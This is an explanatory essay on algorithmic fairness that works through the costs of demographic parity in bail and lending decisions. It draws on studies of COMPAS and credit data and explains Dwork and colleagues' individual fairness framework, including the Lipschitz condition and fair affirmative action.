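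A longer version of the 2018 paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), illustrates the problem with diabetes. Here the positive classification is an invitation to a blood test, which people at sufficient risk should want. Using a survey of about 15,000 American adults, they estimate each person's risk from age, body mass index and race. About 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans have diabetes. Testing everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent would cover 81 percent of the Asian group and 69 percent of the white group. To test 75 percent of both, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian patients and lower it to 1 percent for white ones. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they should have, while some white patients would have one that isn't worth the trouble.

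Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of group risk distributions, no rule that maximizes utility satisfies parity. "Almost every" means that smooth distributions picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions exist because two differently shaped distributions can happen to have the same share of people above the threshold, but a tiny change in either would make those shares unequal.

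The theorem is less damaging to parity than it sounds. It concerns exact equality, so it applies as much to detention rates of 25.0 and 25.1 percent as to rates of 10 and 40 percent. Closing the first gap would do almost no harm. Whether parity does serious harm depends on how far apart the groups' risk distributions are.

### When the mistakes are forced

Parity forces a court to decide against risk only if four conditions hold. The first is that a different share of each group has a risk above the threshold *c*. These shares can differ even when the base rates are equal, as with groups C and D, and they can be the same when the base rates differ. For example, if everyone in both groups has a risk below *c*, the court should release them all, which also satisfies parity.

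The scores must also be accurate. Detaining the 150 people from B under parity is a clear case of harm only if their risk really is 10 percent. If the scores understate their risk, or if label bias inflates the scores in A, equal rates might be closer to those an accurate tool would produce.

A third condition is that the court can only detain or release. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention community supervision as a way to reduce the harm from errors. Suppose supervision halved the risk of the 150 high-risk people released from A. Their expected reoffences would drop from 75 to 37.5, and the court would still detain equal shares of the two groups. But it would supervise people from A and nobody from B, and anyone who demands equal detention rates may well demand equal supervision rates too.

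Finally, parity has to be a strict requirement. If the court may let the detention rates differ by 10 percentage points, it can detain 300 people from A and 200 from B. That takes 100 exchanges instead of 150, and the expected number of reoffences falls from 210 to 190. If the gap under a single threshold is already within the tolerance, the court doesn't have to change any decisions.

With smoother distributions, a tolerance prevents more of the harm than this. To narrow the gap, a court first exchanges people just above the threshold in one group for people just below it in the other. Their risks are nearly the same, so exchanging them does little harm, but the harm grows as the court moves further from the threshold. If people are spread about evenly around it, closing half the gap does only about a quarter as much harm as closing all of it. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues write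 that the spirit of their critique also covers approximate parity. They are right in that any binding limit pushes decisions away from risk, but a modest tolerance can remove most of the harm.

### Detain more or release more

The example with equal rates kept the number of places at 500. Parity does not require a fixed number, and a court that can change it has many more options. The table compares some of these options for groups A and B.

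| Rule | Detained from A | Detained from B | Harmless people detained | Expected reoffences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 30 percent | 400 | 100 | 250 | 150 |
| Equal rates, 10 percent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Equal rates, 25 percent | 250 | 250 | 310 | 210 |
| Equal rates, 40 percent | 400 | 400 | 520 | 120 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Detain everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 0 |

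All but the first satisfy parity perfectly. Berk and colleagues treat assigning everyone to the same class as a trivial case that makes no sense in practice. For detention before trial, releasing everyone is less absurd than they suggest. Someone who thinks that detaining a person does more than half as much harm as a violent crime would release everyone in this example, including those at 50 percent risk, even without a rule about equal rates.

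For anyone else, the choice depends on *c*. With *c* at 0.2, the best of these options under parity is to detain 40 percent of each group. With *c* at 0.4, it is to detain 10 percent. At exactly 0.3, the three middle options tie, each with a total utility (crimes prevented minus 0.3 per detention) of 40, compared with 100 for the single threshold. Parity can therefore lead a court with a low *c* to jail harmless people and a court with a high *c* to release dangerous ones, so critics who object to either result can be right.

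Detaining 40 percent of each group treats A as the single threshold did, but jails 300 more people from B, all of them low-risk. Their detention prevents an expected 30 crimes but does not benefit any defendant in A. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this kind of result "levelling down", where a method achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other. They blame the way researchers measure fairness. A measure based only on the gap between groups improves by the same amount whether the worse-off group's situation gets better or the better-off group's gets worse.

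A supporter of parity could avoid this result by adding a second rule, for instance that the court may equalize its rates only by releasing people. The court in the example would then detain 100 people from each group. Nobody at low risk would go to jail, but the expected number of reoffences would double from 150 to 300. The extra rule determines who is harmed by equalizing the rates, in this case the victims of the additional crimes.

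### The same safety with fewer people in jail

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a court using any other rule could switch to a single threshold and "detain fewer defendants while achieving the same public safety benefits". They therefore deny that parity offers a benefit such as fewer detentions or fewer crimes, though the trade-off in the table may suggest one.

The example supports them. With equal rates and 500 places, the court prevents 190 of the 400 expected crimes. If it detained only people at 50 percent risk, it could prevent the same number by detaining 380 people, 120 fewer.

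Only group B would have fewer detentions, however. If the court chose the 380 detainees at random from all 500 people at 50 percent risk, about 304 would come from A and 76 from B. Under parity, each group had 250 people in jail. Switching to the single threshold would therefore free about 174 people in B and jail about 54 more in A.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that parity harms the group it is supposed to protect. Most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so detaining a high-risk defendant mostly benefits that defendant's own community. In the example, the switch would reduce the expected number of reoffences by members of A from 135 to 108. If the victims also belong to A, the group gets 27 fewer violent crimes in return for 54 more detentions, which is a gain as long as *c* is below one half.

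The answer assumes that one value of *c* is right for everyone, and the people affected might disagree. A community with many members already in jail could reasonably consider each further detention more harmful. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for this, writing that detaining black defendants may, hypothetically, do more social harm than detaining white defendants, and that this could justify different thresholds. The harm also varies within groups, since jailing a child's only carer does more damage than jailing someone without dependants. A court that took these differences into account would no longer use a single threshold, but its detention rates might still be unequal.

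Corbett-Davies and colleagues also call their utility function "immediate" because it leaves out long-term effects. A different lending standard for a minority might distribute wealth more productively over time, and a university may want a varied class rather than the applicants with the best individual prospects. In such cases the value of a decision depends on other decisions, so the proof that a single threshold is best no longer applies.

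The 2023 version uses diabetes tests to argue for thresholds because those decisions have no such side effects. The threshold that is best for the population is also best for each patient, so departing from it harms the patients whose treatment changes. Detention, however, harms the defendant and benefits other people. Under parity, the court released 150 high-risk people from A whom the single threshold would keep in jail, and an expected 75 of them would commit no violent crime.

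## Court and credit records: how large the cost was

Researchers have estimated the cost of parity from old court and credit records, where they already know how most cases turned out.

### Broward County

The best-known estimate comes from the 2017 paper in which Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that parity requires separate thresholds. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected in Broward County to investigate COMPAS. Their sample was 3,377 black and white defendants who had received a COMPAS score within 30 days of an arrest, excluding ordinary traffic cases. Each defendant had either been arrested for a violent offence within two years of the score or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest.

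COMPAS scores are coarse, and nobody had fitted them to Broward County, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. It used every available fact except race, and adding race did not improve it. Given one randomly chosen person who was later arrested for a violent crime and one who was not, the new model scores the first higher 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for COMPAS.

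They then imagined a court that detains 30 percent of all defendants, which is the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. For each fairness criterion they found the thresholds that prevent the most violent crime with that many places, and compared the result with a single threshold for everyone. They trained the model and set the thresholds on 70 percent of the records, measured the results on the other 30 percent, and repeated this for 100 random splits. On average, they found:

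| Criterion | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17 percent | 9 percent |
| Predictive equality | 14 percent | 7 percent |
| Conditional parity | 10 percent | 4 percent |

Conditional parity requires equal detention rates only among defendants who are alike in some respect that the court considers legitimate. Here, defendants were grouped by their number of prior convictions, in four bands from none to five or more. This criterion has the lowest cost because it lets the court detain more people from a group with longer records. If the court treated every recorded fact as legitimate, the criterion would have no cost, because it would no longer restrict the court.

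The single threshold also had a drawback, because it detained a larger share of black defendants (40 percent) than of white defendants (18 percent). Among defendants who had no later violent arrest, it detained 32 percent of those who were black and 14 percent of those who were white.

These detention rates largely explain the 17 percent. An overall rate of 30 percent implies that about 545 of every 1,000 defendants are black. The single threshold then detains 218 black and 82 white defendants, while parity detains 164 and 136. Parity therefore replaces about 54 black defendants above the threshold with white defendants below it. That is 18 percent of the 300 detained, and the difference from 17 percent is due to rounding. About nine in ten defendants would get the same decision under either rule.

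"Low risk" in the table means only that a person falls below the single threshold. These people are not the harmless prisoners of Berk and colleagues' example, and some may be just below the threshold. The table gives the rise in crime as a percentage, without the number of crimes. Suppose that 70 of the 700 people released under the single threshold would be arrested for a violent crime. A 9 percent rise would then mean about six more, from exchanging 54 detained people for 54 released ones. On that assumption, the people released because of parity would be, on average, about 12 percentage points riskier than the people detained instead, compared with a gap of 40 points in the example of groups A and B.

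The estimate covers one county and one detention rate. Each test used about 1,000 people, roughly 300 of them detained, and the published averages do not show how much the results varied between splits of the data. Still, the estimated loss from requiring demographic parity is more than trivial, though well below what the most extreme hypothetical cases suggest.

### Credit scores

A year earlier, Hardt and colleagues had measured the cost of parity to a lender. In their study, a positive classification is favourable because it means getting a loan. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which they call FICO scores after the best-known American brand, and compared Asian, white, Hispanic and black people. They counted people as defaulters if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

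Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their best rates, and about 82 percent of people at that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender who breaks even on a borrower with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. Such a lender loses about 4.6 times as much on a defaulter as it earns on a reliable borrower. Lending to 100 people who each have a 60 percent chance of repaying would wipe out the profit from about 170 people with a 95 percent chance. A rule soon becomes expensive if it makes the lender go far below its preferred threshold in one group or turn away good borrowers in another.

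The lender earns the most by choosing the most profitable threshold for each group separately. A single threshold for all four groups kept 99.3 percent of that maximum profit, so using race to set thresholds added very little. Equal opportunity kept 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. Demographic parity cost the lender 30 percent of its maximum profit, over four times as much as equal opportunity.

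The single threshold made it much harder for black people who would not default to get a loan than for white or Asian people who would not. Parity reversed this gap, making loans easier to get for black people who would not default.

The 30 percent comes from real scores but a hypothetical lender with hypothetical profits, so it is not an estimate of what a bank would lose. It and the percentages for the other criteria change with the break-even point. Hardt and colleagues also chose default on *any* account as the outcome because it showed the differences between the criteria more clearly. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2 percent.

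*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a later comparison, also found that parity generally costs more than equal opportunity. But every model lost money under the paper's standard settings, which were a 10 percent interest rate and a 70 percent loss on each default. The unrestricted model lost $180,000, while one restricted to ignore the protected characteristics lost $154,000. Since the restricted model lost less, the unrestricted one was not earning as much as it could, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the cost of fairness.

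### Newer tests

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai imposed parity on COMPAS data again in 2026 by training a range of models and picking one with almost equal rates. Accuracy fell from 76 to 53 percent for black defendants and from 82 to 78 percent for everyone else. These figures measure how well the models reproduced COMPAS's own division into high and low scores, because the main dataset does not record who reoffended.

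To learn about reoffending, they turned to a smaller dataset with two years of follow-up. Their tables count "low risk" as the positive prediction. In terms of high-risk labels, the results were:

| | Black defendants, standard model | Black defendants, parity | Others, standard model | Others, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
| Labelled high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
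| Labelled high risk but did not reoffend | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Labelled low risk but reoffended | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The new model came close to equal rates by labelling almost everyone low risk. Only 23 of the 1,244 people still had a high-risk label, down from 300. High-risk labels for people who did not reoffend fell from 90 to 3, while missed reoffenders rose from 231 to 421. Parity did not require most of this change, because a court could have equalized its rates and still labelled 300 people high risk, about 150 in each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues held the number of detentions fixed to separate the effect of equal rates from the effect of releasing more people. The 2026 figures are therefore not evidence for or against their 9 percent estimate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that critics overstate the drawbacks of parity, but they base this on bias in arrest records.

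They also summarize an earlier study of American mortgage applications from 2019, which one of them co-wrote. An adjusted model cut the gap in approval rates between black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. It approved 12,494 black applicants instead of 4,722, and 157,679 others instead of 148,611. Overall accuracy dropped by about 3 points, and accuracy for black applicants by almost 15. The false positive rate, here the share of wrongly approved applications, rose by 362 percent. But the model had learned from lenders' past decisions, so a "wrongly" approved application was simply one that a lender had refused. The records do not show whether those applicants would have repaid, so the cost of the extra approvals can't be calculated from them.

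All of these estimates assume that a court or lender can achieve equal rates. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested this with a standard software tool that sets separate thresholds for each group. The eight tests covered COMPAS, consumer and farm loans, law school admissions, health care and other areas, with two or three kinds of model in each. The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the original model's rates differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where they differed by less than 5 points.

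The tool chose its thresholds on the data used to train the models, and a threshold that equalizes rates there may not do so for new people. Very small groups are also a problem because a few decisions can change their rates substantially. In each of the five failures among the large gaps, the result reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data. The finding about small gaps is tentative because it rests on only four cases, but it suggests that a court whose rates are already close could lose accuracy by enforcing parity and still end up further from it.

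### Women and men with the same score

The example of harmless women in prison depends on a difference in risk between the sexes, which the COMPAS records can partly test. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Allen Downey (2025) compared 5,819 men and 1,395 women from the ProPublica data. Within two years, 47 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women had a new charge, violent or not.

COMPAS had almost the same error rates for men and women. The false positive rate was 32 percent for both, and it missed 37 percent of the men and 39 percent of the women who had a new charge. But 64 percent of the men it labelled high risk had a new charge, compared with 51 percent of the women. At every score, women were less likely than men to have a new charge. Downey estimates that women received scores one or two points higher than men who were equally likely to reoffend. COMPAS does not show this problem for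 race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60 percent of white and 61 percent of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

Downey's counts also show that COMPAS came close to parity. It labelled 47 percent of the men and 42 percent of the women high risk, a gap of less than 5 points, although their base rates differ by almost 12. Nobody had asked for equal rates, but the tool came near to them by overstating the risk of women. A judge who relied on it would jail some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. This matches the direction, if not necessarily the size, of the effect that Berk and colleagues warned of.

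About 24 percent of the women labelled low risk in these records had a new charge. A court could close the remaining gap by labelling about 62 more women high risk. If these women resembled the average woman labelled low risk, 47 of them would not have had a new charge. The true number is probably lower, because a court would start with the women closest to the threshold.

For groups with these sizes and base rates, demographic parity makes at least about 162 mistakes unavoidable, far fewer than the 2,498 COMPAS made on these defendants without any parity rule.

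Downey also calculates that for predictions to be equally reliable for both sexes, the threshold would have to be about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The error rates he reports for those thresholds imply that a court would label about 53 percent of men and 15 percent of women high risk. It would miss 74 percent of the women and 31 percent of the men who were later charged again.

### A different criterion, a wider gap

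Berk and colleagues' data concern a criterion other than demographic parity, though they are sometimes mentioned in discussions of parity. The researchers had records of 13,396 black and 6,604 white people from arraignments, the early hearings at which a magistrate decides whom to release. They built a separate model for each group to predict whether a person would be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months. They tuned the models to make predictions of *no* violent arrest equally reliable for both groups, and 93 percent of those predictions were correct for black defendants and 94 percent for white defendants.

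The base rates of violent arrest were 11 percent for black defendants and 6 percent for white defendants. If a magistrate released every white defendant, 94 percent of the releases would be correct, so the model for white defendants needed to flag very few people. If the magistrate released every black defendant, 89 percent would be correct. To raise that to 93 percent, the model for black defendants had to classify many of them as dangerous. Its false positive rate was 24 percent, compared with 2 percent for white defendants. It missed 49 percent of the black defendants who had a violent arrest, while the model for white defendants missed 93 percent of the white defendants who had one.

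At these rates, the models labelled about 27 percent of black and 2 percent of white defendants violent. The gap between the groups was 25 points in classifications, compared with 5 points in base rates. Different base rates were only part of the cause, since Berk and colleagues found that some facts predicted violence well in one group and poorly in the other. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports a similar effect in the COMPAS data. When precision had to be equal across groups, the best rule under one weighting of the errors used a risk threshold of 27 percent for white defendants and 5 percent for all others. It therefore detained nearly every defendant who was not white.

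Both results show that when base rates differ, a criterion that sounds as reasonable as demographic parity can push groups' detention rates much further apart. Neither result measures what is lost by requiring demographic parity, which would have ruled out both outcomes.

### People, judges and time missing from the records

The Broward estimate leaves out defendants who stayed in custody. This matters most if judges knew things that the files do not contain. Suppose two men have identical records, but a judge jails one of them because he has threatened a witness. Only the released man's behaviour enters the data, so a model trained on the data will underestimate the risk of people like the jailed man.

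In *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) studied 1,990 defendants from Prince William County, Virginia, whose records did not show what happened after the first arrest. They treated the recommendation of the state's risk tool and the judge's decision as two imperfect signals of the missing outcome, and estimated wrongful detention rates of 40 percent for white defendants and 51 percent for black defendants. These estimates depend on the statistical model, and nobody can check them without outcome data.

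The Virginia records also show how far judges can depart from a tool's recommendations. The tool recommended detention for 13 percent of the defendants, and judges detained 52 percent. For black defendants the figures were 19 and 59 percent, and for white defendants 7 and 45 percent. Equalizing the tool's recommendations between the two groups would therefore not have guaranteed equal detention rates. The 9 percent figure from Broward County likewise applies to a court that always follows its thresholds.

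Judges may also respond to the same information differently depending on the defendant. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read short accounts of invented cases, some with an estimate of the risk of reoffending. When the estimate was included, the probability of incarceration fell from 59.5 to 44.4 percent for affluent defendants but rose from 45.8 to 61.2 percent for relatively poor ones. An analyst who re-sorts old records by score cannot predict such reactions.

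The estimates also cover too short a period. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite research showing that detention before trial makes a conviction more likely and a later job less likely, and that even a short time in the system increases reoffending. If so, jailing a low-risk person may prevent little crime now and cause more later, which the Broward calculation leaves out. The length of follow-up can also affect comparisons between groups. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) found that racial differences in reoffending among people with low risk scores became detectable only after about nine months. A court looking only at the few months before trial might therefore see a smaller difference than one using a two-year record.

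Studying a real change in release policy avoids some of these problems. New Jersey largely abandoned cash bail, which reduced the number of people in jail before trial by thousands a year. *Evaluating Firearm Violence After New Jersey's Cash Bail Reform* found no significant change in gun deaths or shootings over the next three years, either overall or within racial groups. However, the reform did not require equal detention rates, and statewide shootings are a rough measure of what released defendants do. A 9 percent rise in violent arrests among them could easily go unnoticed in such figures.

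## Treating similar people similarly: the alternative of Dwork and colleagues

*Fairness Through Awareness* devotes about a page to the three cases against parity and much of the rest to a replacement, which other researchers now call *individual fairness*. Under this approach, a procedure should treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Dwork and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical condition, show how to find the best rule that meets it, and work out when such a rule will also produce equal rates.

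### A distance between people

The condition needs a *similarity metric*, a function that gives a number d(x, y) for each pair of people x and y. A distance of 0 means that no difference between them matters for the decision, and 1 means that they differ as much as two people can. Each metric is specific to one task. In a 2016 interview with Quanta Magazine, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork said that it makes sense to distinguish between people when advertising hair products in ways that would be illegal when advertising loans.

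Building the metric also requires the "awareness" of the title, by which Dwork told Quanta Magazine she meant "cross-cultural awareness". For the recruiter who looked for economics students, a good metric would put a talented engineer from the protected group S close to a talented economist from the majority. Nobody could build that metric without knowing who belongs to S, so the proposal is the opposite of "fairness through blindness".

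Dwork and colleagues do not trust the firm that makes the decisions to define similarity. They expect a regulator to impose the similarity metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. The firm still chooses its own goals. Under the same metric of creditworthiness, for instance, one advertiser could seek customers with good credit and another could seek customers with poor credit. In criminal justice, a legislature might set the metric and leave courts to weigh detentions against crimes.

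### Chances in place of verdicts

The procedures that Dwork and colleagues consider are *randomized*: they give each person a probability of each outcome. If M is the procedure, Mx stands for the probabilities it gives to person x. The fairness rule, called the *Lipschitz condition* after a standard limit on how quickly a function may change, is

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

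D measures how differently the procedure treats the two people. In the basic version, it is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities. When the only outcomes are detention and release, D is the difference between their chances of detention. If two defendants are 0.1 apart and one has a 30 percent chance of detention, the other's chance must be between 20 and 40 percent.

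Dwork and colleagues use probabilities because a rule that gives only definite answers can hardly ever meet the condition. Suppose defendants' risks run smoothly from 0 to 100 percent and a court detains everyone at 30 percent or more. It then jails a person at 30.1 percent and releases a person at 29.9 percent, although the two are almost identical. A different threshold would only move the problem to a different pair. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) prove a general version of this for any rule that gives only definite answers, unless it gives everyone the same answer.

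A random threshold removes the jump. If the court picks its threshold at random, with equal odds across the range from 20 to 40 percent, the chance of detention rises by 5 percentage points for each percentage point of risk in that range. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study people who can change their records to get a better decision, such as students who take up activities to impress a college. They prove that a fixed threshold violates the condition in that setting too, and that a random one satisfies it as long as the draw is spread widely enough.

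Dwork and colleagues also prove that the condition still holds after any later step that depends only on the initial classification. In the advertising case, if the tracking network gives two visitors similar chances of landing in each market segment, they will have similar chances of seeing each credit card, however the bank uses the segments.

### The best rule a court could find

Many rules meet the condition, so there has to be some way of choosing between them. Dwork and colleagues use a *loss function* L(x, a), which states how bad outcome *a* would be for the decision-maker in the case of person x. The task is then to

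minimize the average expected loss, subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair

This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. For a court with 2,000 defendants, the unknowns are 2,000 chances of detention, and there are about two million pairs to compare. The solution covers only the people in the program, so a court that sees new defendants every day would need a way to extend it to them. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this as a further difficulty.

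Groups A and B from the earlier example make the program small enough to solve by hand. Of the 2,000 defendants, 500 have a risk of 50 percent (400 in A and 100 in B), 1,500 have a risk of 10 percent, and the court has 500 places. Suppose the metric depends only on risk. Two people in the same band are then at distance 0 and must have the same chance of detention, whichever group they belong to. Let *h* be the chance for high-risk people, *l* the chance for low-risk people, and δ the distance between the bands. The court prevents the most crime by making *h* as much larger than *l* as the metric allows, so

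h − l = δ and 500h + 1,500l = 500

If δ is 1, the solution is to detain every high-risk person and nobody else, as the single threshold of 30 percent does. If δ is 0.4, the court must detain 55 percent of high-risk people (275) and 15 percent of low-risk people (225). It can then expect 240 reoffences from the people it releases, which is 90 more than under the single threshold and 30 more than under demographic parity with separate thresholds.

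| Distance between the bands | High-risk people detained | Low-risk people detained | Gap between the groups' detention rates | Expected reoffences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 0 percent | 30 points | 150 |
| 0.8 | 85 percent | 5 percent | 24 points | 180 |
| 0.6 | 70 percent | 10 percent | 18 points | 210 |
| 0.4 | 55 percent | 15 percent | 12 points | 240 |
| 0 | 25 percent | 25 percent | 0 points | 300 |

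The rule in every row treats similar people similarly. The risk scores are also the same in every row, and changing only the metric is enough to turn the court's preferred rule into a lottery. When the metric puts low-risk and high-risk people 0.6 apart, the rule allows exactly as much crime as parity does, and at any smaller distance it allows more. So the objection that parity forces a court to jail low-risk people and release high-risk ones also applies to individual fairness, unless the metric puts the two kinds of people far enough apart.

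The comparison with parity also depends on filling all 500 places. If the court can leave places empty and still counts each detention as 0.3 violent crimes, its best rule at a distance of 0.4 is to detain 40 percent of high-risk people and no one else. The total utility is then 40, the same as under the best parity rule.

### What the condition allows and how to draw lots

The Lipschitz condition limits how differently a procedure may treat two people, but it never requires different treatment. Releasing everyone or jailing everyone satisfies it under any metric. If the bands are 1 apart, a court could detain low-risk people and release all the high-risk ones. It could not choose well in group A and badly in group B, because people in the same band must have the same chance in both groups. The condition therefore rules out the self-fulfilling prophecy, which parity permits. To make one group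 look bad, a decision-maker would have to make equally bad choices about everyone else, and so do itself much more harm.

Randomness matters little when it decides which credit card a visitor sees, but in a bail hearing it means that two defendants with the same record may get different decisions. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, note that even one person may get different decisions at different times, which goes against ordinary ideas of fairness. They also show that how the lots are drawn matters. If two defendants have detention chances of 55 and 54 percent and the court draws separately for each, they will get different decisions about half the time. If the court instead draws one number between 0 and 1 for everybody and detains each person whose chance is at least that number, they will get different decisions only 1 percent of the time.

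With a shared draw, however, the number of detainees varies a great deal. With chances of 55 and 15 percent, the court in the example would jail all 2,000 defendants 15 percent of the time, only the 500 high-risk ones 40 percent of the time, and nobody 45 percent of the time. The average is still 500, but a court with 500 places could not work this way. Wu, Chen and Liu propose a compromise that keeps the total steadier and usually gives close pairs the same decision.

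Dwork and colleagues offer a second way to measure the difference in treatment, using the ratio between probabilities. If two people are at distance *d*, no outcome may be more than e<sup>d</sup> times as likely for one as for the other, where e is about 2.718. They consider this measure potentially better because very different people can be much more than 1 apart. It is also stricter at the extremes. At any finite distance, if low-risk people have no chance of detention, high-risk people can't have any either, which rules out the single threshold. With the bands 1 apart on this scale, the best rule detains about 48 percent of high-risk people and 17 percent of low-risk people, with about 255 expected reoffences.

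The ratio version generalizes *differential privacy*, Dwork's best-known invention, which limits how much the answers to questions about a database can reveal about any one person in it. In differential privacy, databases take the place of people, and the distance between two databases is proportional to the number of records in which they differ.

### When similar treatment gives equal rates

In the table, the gap between the two groups' detention rates is always 0.3 times the distance between the bands. Theorem 3.3 in the paper gives the general rule using the *Earthmover distance*, which treats each group as a pile of earth spread over the positions of its members. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it moves.

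In group A, 40 percent of people are in the high-risk band, compared with 10 percent in group B. Making A's distribution match B's requires moving 30 percent of A's people out of the high-risk band and into the other. The Earthmover distance is 0.3 if the bands are 1 apart and 0.12 if they are 0.4 apart.

By the theorem, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in rates that a rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition can produce equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. In the example, the largest possible gaps are 30 and 12 percentage points, and the court's best rules reach both.

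One half of the proof shows that no rule can produce a larger gap. If each member of A is paired with a member of B, with people split into fractions where necessary, the gap between the detention rates is the average difference between partners' chances of detention. By the Lipschitz condition, each difference is at most the distance between the partners, so the gap is at most the average distance. This holds for every pairing, so the gap is at most the smallest average distance, which is the Earthmover distance.

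The other half shows that some rule reaches the limit. Finding the rule with the widest gap is a linear program, and so is finding the most efficient way to move the earth. The two programs are *duals*: they use the same numbers but exchange the roles of unknowns and constraints. By a standard theorem, such a pair has the same optimal value. The assumption about distances is necessary because chances must stay between 0 and 1. If the bands were 2 apart, the Earthmover distance would be 0.6, but the gap could still not exceed 0.3.

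The theorem can be used to predict whether similar treatment will produce nearly equal rates. A court that wanted a guaranteed gap of no more than 5 points would need the bands to be no more than one sixth apart. It would then detain 37.5 percent of high-risk people and about 21 percent of low-risk people, and it could expect 275 reoffences. The guarantee depends on how the groups are distributed under the metric, which their base rates alone do not determine. Groups C and D, discussed earlier, both had a base rate of 20 percent, but everyone in C had a 20 percent risk, while D was divided between people at 35 percent and people at 5 percent. If the metric is the difference in risk, the Earthmover distance between the two groups is 0.15.

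### Requiring both at once

If two groups are far apart, a court can insist on both parity and similar treatment, but it will have almost no choice in how it assigns detention. In the example, the detention rate is 0.4*h* + 0.6*l* in group A and 0.1*h* + 0.9*l* in group B, so parity requires *h* to equal *l*. With 500 places, everyone must have a 25 percent chance of detention, and the expected number of reoffences is 300, twice as many as under the single threshold.

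Likewise, the lender with two advertisements could satisfy both parity and similar treatment only by using rules that ignore credit scores. Dwork and colleagues call such rules "trivial".

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, set such solutions aside and ask whether the *best* predictions under parity can meet a Lipschitz condition. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this is impossible unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. Allowing treatment to differ by ten or a hundred times the distance between two people does not help, because the best correction gives different results to people who have the same original prediction but belong to different groups. The distance between these people is zero, and so is any multiple of it. Simply adding random noise to the corrected predictions does not help either.

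Their example is a college that predicts the grades of male and female applicants. To satisfy parity while changing the predictions as little as possible, the college averages the predictions for men and women at the same percentile. Suppose the men's predictions are 0.4 grade points below the women's at every percentile. The correction raises each man's prediction by 0.2 and lowers each woman's by 0.2, so a man and a woman who both started at 3.2 end up at 3.4 and 3.0. A looser rule that lets the results of close applicants differ by up to a fixed amount could allow this if the amount were large enough.

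Xu and Strohmer see two ideas of similarity. Under parity, the college treats people alike if they rank the same within their own group, while under individual fairness it compares them across the whole population. The earlier proposal to replace risk scores with percentiles within each race was based on the first idea.

The size of the conflict depends on how different the groups are, as one would expect from the Earthmover theorem. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe an experiment by Zhou on census income records. Zhou applied a correction designed to equalize the groups' results and measured how much the results of similar people then differed. These gaps were larger when the groups' characteristics were further apart, and a difference in averages was more likely to cause them than a difference in spread.

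### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues rejected parity as a definition of fairness but not as a policy aim. They write that it can have "several desirable features", and they designed "fair affirmative action" for cases where a society wants equal rates and the groups differ. The procedure guarantees parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, giving it up only between the groups.

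The procedure has two steps. The first matches each member of S to people outside S. A member can be matched partly to one outsider and partly to another. The matches must together cover the outsiders evenly, similar members of S must have similar matches, and the average distance between matched people must be as small as possible.

In the second step, the decision-maker solves the linear program for the outsiders alone, with a loss function that also counts losses for the members of S matched to them. Each member of S then gets the average treatment of his or her matches. Because the matches cover the outsiders evenly, S as a whole receives each outcome at the same rate as the outsiders.

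In the court example, let A be the group S and let the bands be 1 apart. Only 10 percent of group B is high-risk, so only 10 percent of the matches can be with high-risk people in B. The best matching assigns each low-risk person in A to low-risk people in B. It splits the match of each high-risk person in A, with one quarter going to B's high-risk people and three quarters to its low-risk people. With 500 places, the court detains all the high-risk people in B and one in six of the low-risk ones. A low-risk person in A therefore also has a one in six chance of detention. For a high-risk person in A, the chance is one quarter of 100 percent plus three quarters of one in six, which is 37.5 percent.

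| | High-risk, group A | Low-risk, group A | High-risk, group B | Low-risk, group B | Expected reoffences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 100 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent | 0 percent | 150 |
| Parity with separate thresholds | 62.5 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent | 16.7 percent | 210 |
| Fair affirmative action | 37.5 percent | 16.7 percent | 100 percent | 16.7 percent | 250 |
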